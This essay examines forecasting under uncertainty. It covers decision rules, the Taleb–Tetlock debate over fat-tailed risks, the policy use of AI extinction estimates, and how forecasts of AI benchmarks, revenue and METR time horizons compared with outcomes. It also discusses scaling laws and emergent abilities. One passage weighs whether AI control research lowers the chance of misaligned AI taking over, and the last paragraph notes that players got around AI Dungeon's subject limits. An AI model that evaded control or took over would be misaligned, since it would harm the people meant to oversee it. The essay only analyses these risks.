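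A forecaster can reply that choosing plan B makes sense only for some probabilities. Let p be the probability that the system works as promised, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected payoff is then 1 + 9p for plan A and 5.5 + 1.5p for plan B, so plan A is better when p exceeds 60%. If the hospital's managers are 90% sure the system will work, they give up 2.25 units on average by choosing B. They may still want B because the hospital couldn't survive a bad year, but then the payoffs in the table are wrong, since they don't reflect how bad a zero would be.

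The calculation also helps the other side, because the managers don't need a precise value for p. If the two bad futures aren't equally likely, the dividing line moves only between about 57% and 62.5%, so the managers just need to know whether p is clearly above or below that range.

A harder problem is that the regret rule's choice depends on which plans and futures are on the list. Suppose a consultant proposes a reckless plan C that scores 14 if the system works and 0 otherwise. In the first future, the regret from B rises from 3 to 7 and the regret from A rises from 0 to 4. The largest regrets are now 5 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so adding C makes the rule switch from B to A, even though the hospital doesn't adopt C.

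Adding a future can have the same effect. If an epidemic would make the full system worth 9 under plan A and 2 under plan B, the regret from B in that future is 7, and the original rule selects A. A planner must either treat the epidemic as impossible by leaving it off the list or give it the same standing as a price rise by including it. This method has no way to deal with futures missing from the list, which is a problem for people who expect surprises they haven't imagined.

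Planners partly get around this by watching for signs that a plan is about to fail. Pease recommends the same when forecasting is impossible and the stakes are high. He suggests watching for the first time a machine distinguishes a fact from an assertion, notices that something expected is missing, or asks why. But such signs need definitions as exact as a forecast's. Two people could easily disagree about whether today's chatbots have done all of these things or none.

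### Taleb, Tetlock and the size of a disaster

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a different objection to forecasting. He thinks that even a correct probability may be the wrong thing to know. He made this point jointly with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes bets with a yes-or-no outcome from exposures whose size varies. They warn that using yes-or-no bets to protect against exposures of varying size can lead to disaster.

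For example, suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people next year. They may still disagree enormously about how many deaths to expect. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above a threshold K as

G = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

where P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x. The first term is the threshold multiplied by its probability, here 10,000 deaths. The second term adds the losses beyond the threshold, and the 1% figure doesn't determine it.

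The expected number of deaths depends on how quickly the probability falls as the disaster gets bigger. In a fat-tailed distribution, P(x) falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, and a small α means that huge disasters remain fairly likely. The two forecasters should expect about 15,000 deaths from pandemics above the threshold if α is 3, but about 1.8 million if α is 0.5, even with deaths capped at a world population of 8 billion. Taleb and his co-authors put α for pandemics well below 1.

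Past averages don't help predict such quantities. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate that with a tail exponent (α) of about 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations allow for a bell curve. They also argue that uncertainty about a growth rate raises the expected damage. If 100 infections grow by 10% a day, there will be about 30,000 after 60 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the expected number is about 50,000, although the average rate is still 10%.

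They conclude from this that people should take precautions early instead of waiting for better data, just as a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill gets off while the plane is still on the ground. They limit the advice to risks that multiply and threaten a whole system, and they grant that some claims of risk are frivolous. In passing, they call superforecasting a "masquerade", because we can learn little about the extremes from a good record on yes-or-no questions.

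In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer that the tournaments were not designed to measure extremes. The US intelligence community funded them to improve its analysts' short-term forecasts, and experts chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

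They then argue that forecasting and precaution complement each other. Anyone who raises alarms has to trade missed threats against false alarms. According to curves they drew from earlier tournament results, a decision-maker who wants to catch half of the real threats must accept false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases if she relies on superforecasters, and in 31% if she relies on ordinary forecasters. If she wants to catch 84% of the threats, the figures are 50% and 67%. Better forecasters therefore let her catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. Taleb's arguments concern how many false alarms she should accept in order to miss fewer threats, and they may well persuade her to accept many.

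Tetlock and his co-authors add that nobody can take precautions against everything. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Somebody who ignores one story and acts on another has judged the first less likely or less harmful, even if she doesn't say so. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if his advisers had raised their estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether he would have listened more closely to advisers with a proven record.

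In their 2023 reply, Taleb and his co-authors deny that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary, and say it claimed the opposite for fat-tailed risks. They point out that the probability of passing a threshold can fall while the expected loss rises. For instance, a 10% chance of losing $20 million has an expected loss of $2 million, but a 5% chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $5 million. They also ask what practical difference it would make to refine the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

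The hospital example suggests that a two-point change matters only if it moves the probability across the threshold between two plans, which it usually won't. A change from 1% to 10% crosses many more thresholds. Several probabilities can also give some idea of the expected loss, though Taleb is right that one probability doesn't determine it. A forecaster who assigns 1% to more than a million deaths and 0.3% to more than ten million has implied a tail exponent (α) of about 0.5. If she assigns 0.03% to the second event, the implied α is about 1.5.

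This helps only if she can estimate such small probabilities well. Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and they say nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using tournaments to follow smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, but they accept that this works only if those events really are precursors.

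### A range instead of one number

A forecaster who distrusts exact probabilities can still use probability by holding an imprecise credence, which is a range such as 40% to 80%. More exactly, she has a set of probability functions, like the members of Weatherson's parliament, and her evidence gives her no reason to favour one of them.

She can decide by ranking one plan above another only if it has the higher expected payoff under every probability in her set. If the hospital's range for p is 30% to 50%, plan B is better. If the range is 70% to 90%, plan A is better. If it is 40% to 80%, the rule doesn't rank them. A small improvement to one plan would break a tie but may still leave these plans unranked, so being unranked is different from being equally good.

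In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that, because of unawareness, anyone who wants to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, must use wide ranges. Reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the ratios between old credences, doesn't determine how much probability to leave for unimagined outcomes, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. DiGiovanni adds that the possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample. Someone who likes to act may be quicker to think of reasons her project would help than reasons it would do harm.

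Even the outcomes she has thought of are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which AI leaves people nothing and futures in which it leaves them 1% of the reachable universe. She can split this description into narrower ones, but each will still cover many futures.

DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are untrustworthy. He supposes that this research could lower the probability that an AI takes over and colonises space by up to two percentage points, or raise it by up to one by making AI companies complacent. It could also lower the probability of a future under benevolent humans by up to half a point, or raise it by up to one. DiGiovanni says that he made these numbers up, and that this is the point. Because the research does good overall under some of them and harm under others, he concludes that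 an impartial altruist should suspend judgement about whether it is better than doing nothing.

This argument gives little support to preparing over forecasting. Emergency stockpiles and backup systems also have consequences that nobody has imagined, so an impartial altruist would have to suspend judgement about them too. DiGiovanni accepts that people can usually be precise enough when their aims are local. A hospital can compare its two plans by their effects on its patients, though by this argument it has no way to compare their effects on the whole universe.

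The main objection is that a rational person must have exact probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, supports it with two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both therefore gains $5 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability for the claim will want at least one of the bets, because the first is attractive below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose probability is a range from 10% to 80% may turn down both and so pass up a certain $5.

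A defender of probability ranges can answer that she doesn't have to refuse both bets. Her range permits her to take both if she knows both are coming, or to take the second if she has already refused the first. But then a bet she has already refused may affect whether she takes the next one, which is awkward because the refused bet is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Ranges can also be too wide to be useful. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues that someone whose credence ranges from 0 to 1 can't learn from experience in certain cases. Suppose she sees evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Her range still runs from 0 to 1, because such evidence can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If she had started with 1% to 99%, her range would now be about 9% to 99.9%.

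In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a contest for the best critique of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the contest drew 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. Thornley argued that even someone with imprecise credences can rule out some actions. Suppose there are two possible futures. One plan yields 10 in the first and nothing in the second, another yields nothing in the first and 10 in the second, and a third yields 4 in both. The third is never the best, and tossing a coin between the other two gives an average of 5 in either future, so this person can rule out the third.

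Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the rule is too abrupt. With a range of 61% to 90%, the hospital's plan A is clearly better, but with a range of 59% to 90%, the rule gives no answer. He proposed degrees of preference instead. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. One judge thought Thornley's method gave only weak support to the actions it doesn't rule out, because an action that is best under one probability in the set may be terrible under another.

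### Whether governments should use probabilities of AI extinction

DiGiovanni's argument is about the whole future of the universe, but governments have to decide what to do about AI in the next few years. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking him to trust her judgement. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar cases and no comparable theory, so a forecaster can offer only her judgement.

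Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read on the organisers' graph. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasion, but few changed their minds.

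Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record could show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score.

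These figures are so large because the two forecasters agree on nearly all the questions. On a list of only very rare events, the difference between them would show much sooner. If the cautious forecaster gives each of 460 independent events a 1% chance, then by her own numbers there is only about a 1% chance that none of them happens. It is harder to find 460 rare events similar enough to extinction by AI that success in forecasting them would tell us how far to trust a forecast of extinction.

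Their case is partly political. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their probabilities. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They still think forecasts of economic effects or of performance on well-designed tests could help.

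A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He also thought that a policy should do some good whether the risk is high or negligible. The difference between those two cases matters for a policy that works like insurance. If a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth having once the chance of needing it exceeds 1%, but it does no good if the risk is negligible.

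In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities for rare and unique events. One of her arguments is that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who has been accurate about AI progress. That is a good reason to publish forecasts for the next few years, but a weaker reason to publish forecasts of extinction, because no one would be left afterward to check the record.

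Narayanan and Kapoor propose their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They recommend resilience as the general approach to AI's dangers. Among other things, they want governments to hire more technical experts, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistle-blowers and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because society would then depend on a few companies that might fail or abuse their position.

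Much of this is a good idea on almost any view of AI, and a government can start collecting incident reports without agreeing on a single probability. But resilience works best when the first failures are small enough to recover from and there is time to learn from them. People who think the first serious failure could be unrecoverable, or that change will come within a few years, will want to spend more on prevention. A government choosing between resilience and prevention has to judge which kind of failure is more likely, even if it never states a probability.

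The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three courses for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The report doesn't say how likely each one is. It discusses several layers of safeguards, including ways to make society more resilient, but doesn't recommend particular policies.

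Listing plausible futures without assigning probabilities is a reasonable way for a large group to avoid claiming more agreement than it has, and it keeps readers from planning for only one future. It resembles the first step of robust decision making, in which analysts list the futures, but it doesn't go on to compare plans. The word "plausible" is also as vague as Yudkowsky's "would not be surprised at all", and could mean a 2% chance of dramatic acceleration or a 40% chance. A minister can set up an incident-reporting scheme without knowing which is meant, but she needs to know if she is considering an expensive measure that would help only if progress accelerates.

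## How often, and in which direction, AI forecasters have been surprised

The record of past AI forecasts helps a minister judge whether to take a warning of dramatic acceleration seriously. It matters even more to a forecaster who expects surprises but can't say where they will arise. If AI keeps doing better than she predicted, the next surprise will probably be in the same direction. By conservation of expected evidence, she should raise her forecasts now, until she thinks the next result is as likely to fall short of them as to exceed them.

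### A test for one-sided surprise

For each question, a forecaster can record the probability she had given to a result no higher than the one that occurred. If she gave a 90% chance that the best score on a test would be 60% or less, and the best score was exactly 60%, the result fell at her 90th percentile. Her percentiles imply that, over many independent questions, about a tenth of the results will fall below her 10th percentile, another tenth between her 10th and 20th, and so on.

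Her ranges are too narrow if the results bunch at both ends, and her forecasts are too low if they bunch only at the top. The average percentile is a simple summary and should be close to 50. With 20 independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster has only about a 2% chance of an average above 63. With four questions, she has the same chance of an average above 78, so a few questions can reveal only a large bias.

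The result's percentile in a forecaster's distribution is a fairer measure of surprise than the raw error. Forecasters usually predict the best score that any AI system has achieved, which can't fall. If the record is 7% and a forecaster predicts 13%, she can be too high by at most 6 points but too low by as much as 87. Raw errors would therefore make her look too cautious even if her distribution was skewed enough to allow for this.

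### Language models from 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. The paid forecasters worked on a platform called Hypermind. They gave probability distributions for the end of June in each of the next four years, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. These were their central forecasts for 2022:

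| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Small pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something-Something v2 | Short videos of people handling objects | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Three results were higher than the forecasts and one was lower, which is unremarkable, but the MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1.4% chance of seeing two or more results above her 95th percentile. Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) reports that the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

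The largest miss depended on the timing of one paper. Cotra notes that the result for Minerva, a language model that scored 50% on MATH, was published on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. If it had come out two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, because the best published score until then was about 7%. The forecasts would still have looked too low a year later, since the forecasters didn't expect a score of about 52% until 2025.

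Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

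Steinhardt had expected less than the forecasters did. In July 2022, just after Minerva came out, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. Scores reached 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th. These are good results, but he was also a little lucky, because even a calibrated forecaster has only a one in four chance of two independent results both landing in the middle half of her distributions. The Metaculus community forecast did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU.

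Good forecasts of test scores didn't guarantee good forecasts of what people could do with the models. In mid-2022 Katja Grace's organisation AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do tasks such as writing a high-school history essay. The researchers expected this to take years, but Cotra counts ChatGPT and GPT-4 as having done it within months.

### Superforecasters and specialists

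Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast MATH and MMLU, as well as QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, and the year of AI's first gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared the probabilities that superforecasters and AI specialists had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
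|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read each figure as the chance of a result at least that good, the outcomes fell on average at the 90th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts and the 75th percentile of the specialists'. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would see an average at least as high as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time, and one at least as high as the specialists' about 4% of the time. But all four outcomes depended on progress in language models. If they were so closely linked that they amounted to a single question, those chances would rise to about 10% and 25%, and neither group's record would be very surprising.

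Over all 38 questions that had resolved, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. The specialists had expected faster progress in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. For example, the median specialist expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So the people who underestimated AI weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

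The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI system would solve. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median specialist was substantially underestimating progress.

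A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems, so this miss is smaller than it sounds. Still, it is hard to explain reaching the level forecast for 2030 within weeks by the small size of the test.

The panel's spring 2026 forecasts had a similar problem. They concerned the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure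 of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

By then superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than specialists did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the specialists' was 2030. A reader who adjusted for superforecasters' caution because of the 2022 tournament would have been correcting for a difference that no longer existed on this question.

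The panel also raised its estimate of AI's overall impact. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and while 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. A single upward revision doesn't indicate bad reasoning, but if the averages keep rising survey after survey, participants should ask why they didn't raise them sooner.

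### People who already expected fast progress

Those who follow AI most closely might be expected to do better. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column shows how many of the 80% intervals that respondents gave contained the result:

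| Question | Forecast | Result | Intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
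| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 81% of the respondents' intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the share they had claimed, but only 65% of their intervals for revenue and public concern did. (Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the 86% may be out of date.) These percentages cover hundreds of intervals but only seven outcomes, so they are better evidence of how well people chose their ranges in 2025 than of how well they will do next time.

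The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by accident. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The combined forecast looks accurate because it mixes respondents who expected too little with respondents who overcorrected after the announcement.

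Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how far its models could help with cyberattacks (60%), act on their own (65%), and help people make weapons such as biological ones (30%). Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. If the events were independent, the respondents' estimates implied only a 12% chance that all three would happen. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

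Revenue was the most striking miss. Respondents had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, tripling it in a year would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8 times.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He finds that superforecasters and the public expected much too little progress and that AI specialists did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who allowed 6 to 18 months for developments they predicted within six months would have done pretty well.

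Todd's own forecasts for the best FrontierMath score were 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of his panel forecasts have so far stayed within his intervals, and the two misses were far too low. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to his uncertainty, but it meant that most of his forecasts would be too low together if the faster trend continued, which is what happened.

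More recently, forecasters who had expected faster progress than almost anyone were surprised by how fast it was. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 in response to a METR report that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and his co-authors took to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive of their models. The forecasters all now think it likely that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median was previously about 2030.

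This result is weaker evidence than a test score because it rests on METR's estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Applying the same 80% to 1.3 would give a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times.

### Slower than expected

A list of fields in which AI moved faster than expected is skewed if it was drawn from AI's successes. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay from an earlier contest on the site, begins with such a list by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, which included protein folding, image generation, StarCraft, poker and Winograd schemas. Even among these successes, the essay identifies only one clear surprise on Metaculus. An AI beat a professional at StarCraft in January 2019, when the community still thought this was six months away. The essay counts image generation as a partial surprise and doesn't count the other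 three.

The author then looked at goals that AI hadn't reached. Metaculus users had expected a program to master the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge about two and a half years earlier. The best program still hadn't quite met the conditions, and it had used 1.2 billion frames of play when the question allowed only 50 million. The author rightly concludes that a well-calibrated forecaster overestimates about as often as she underestimates, and admits to not setting a threshold for surprise in advance.

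Machine-learning researchers' forecasts in Grace's 2016 survey were mixed in the same way. According to Cotra, the researchers were fairly well calibrated overall across many milestones, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, while language, including programming, advanced faster. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs around 2026, but it did in 2021. In Steinhardt's contest, the one result below the forecast also concerned something other than raw ability, namely whether a program could resist altered pictures.

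Individual enthusiasts have also overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list of public forecasts, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the grader marked as mostly false. It also includes Aidan McLau's 60% probability that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but no model solved any of these famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

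But the opposite error on the same subject was larger. Todd reports that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of that kind. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, though confirming the solution may take years.

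### Why misses in one direction show up first

People noticed several of these misses before the forecasts were due. A forecast that the best score will be 40% in December fails as soon as a model scores much higher, perhaps in May, but a forecast of 90% can't fail until the year is over.

If a forecaster makes 20 well-calibrated forecasts of year-end record scores, about ten will prove too low and ten too high. By the summer, AI might already have passed four of the low ones, but none of the high ones can be proved wrong until the year ends. Anyone counting misses in the summer would find four, all too low, even though the forecasts were well calibrated.

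This applies to the panel's LiveCodeBench and time-horizon forecasts, to much of Todd's list, and to Cotra's five-months-early check of her own 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). She found that her time-horizon forecast had looked clearly too cautious by March, and that a forecast about AI papers in top mathematics journals was harder to judge than she had thought. The tournament's question about Olympiad gold had a similar flaw, since it asked for the year AI would win and could settle by 2025 only if AI won early. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet avoided this because the end of 2025 would have settled it either way.

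An early miss is still evidence if one asks how likely the forecaster thought that result was by that date. Few people who predicted 97% on FrontierMath for 2030 can have thought 94% likely in 2026. Steinhardt's benchmarks, the tournament's three test scores and AI Digest's survey don't have this problem, because the forecasts were scored on dates fixed in advance. Steinhardt's and the tournament's forecasts were clearly too low on language models. The AI Digest respondents, who forecast later and expected more progress, were about right.

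### How far to correct

A superforecaster could use the four tournament questions to correct her next AI forecast. On a bell curve, the four outcomes averaged 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' medians and 0.75 above the specialists'. She shouldn't raise her forecast by the full 1.4, because four outcomes can easily fall on the same side of the medians by chance.

How much she adds depends on what she believed about her own bias beforehand. Suppose she thought it could well be half a standard deviation in either direction, which is a variance of 0.25. If d is the average distance of the four outcomes from her medians and v is the variance that luck contributes to this average, Bayes's rule gives

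correction = d × 0.25 / (0.25 + v)

For four independent questions, v is 0.25. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625, and if the four always move together, it is 1. Each correction puts her new median at a higher percentile of her old distribution:

| Link between the questions | Superforecasters' new median | Specialists' new median |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76th percentile | 65th percentile |
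| Correlation of 0.5 | 66th percentile | 58th percentile |
| Always move together | 61st percentile | 56th percentile |

A correlation of around 0.5 seems a fair guess for four questions about language models. If a superforecaster first estimates a score at 40%, give or take 10 points, she should raise her estimate to 44%. This is a real change, but much smaller than the misses people remember. The later evidence from the panel and from revenue would justify going somewhat further, though not as far as counting early misses would suggest.

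She should make this correction only for the kinds of forecasts that went wrong, which are those about language models' test scores and probably those about the revenue of the companies that sell the models. She has no reason, from the same record, to expect faster progress in robotics or in resistance to trick inputs, and she should expect less public concern than AI Digest's respondents did. Most forecasters on the panel expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

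A forecaster also shouldn't correct for the same surprise twice. If she raised her forecasts after Minerva and again after o3, the 2022 misses aren't a reason to raise them once more. The respondents who overshot on FrontierMath after o3 were reacting to a real surprise, but they went about 10 points too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees both late and excessive updates in the reactions to METR's report. He thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, but he worries that some now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

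Corrections of this kind apply to the next year or two. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. A forecaster who learns that she has been underestimating test scores has good reason to raise her forecasts of them, but she can't work out from this record alone how much to change her estimate of the risk of extinction.

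## Which parts of machine-learning progress can be predicted

A forecaster can correct for having underestimated test scores, but she still won't know from that whether AI will keep surprising her, or why she can't predict where. Knight's champagne cellar would offer an explanation if AI resembled it: the maker knows roughly what share of his bottles will burst, but not which ones. Some overall measures in machine learning are predictable even though their components are less so, but people disagree about how unpredictable the components are.

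### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is its average surprisal, worked out from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing to train a model. Researchers call this a scaling law, and in its simplest form it is

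L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing always multiplies the loss by about 0.89. The curve can't fall forever, because text has some entropy that no model can remove.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compares model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since the loss falls as predicted only if developers increase all three together. The paper points out that developers can't tell from a predictable loss which tasks a model will be able to do, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model learns to predict.

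Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that making a model larger lowers its average surprisal on those tokens from 5 bits to 0.5. The model goes from hopeless to fairly good at arithmetic, but this improvement lowers its overall loss by only 0.00045 bits, which is too little to notice on a graph.

In Ganguli and colleagues' main example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Hypermind's forecasters later underestimated progress. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues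 compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day.

They also explain why such surprises should continue. A company can estimate how far a larger model will lower the loss, and a lower loss usually means better performance on average, so the investment looks fairly safe. Companies therefore keep building models whose abilities they can't list beforehand. Some abilities stay unknown even after training because nobody has yet made a request that reveals them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked.

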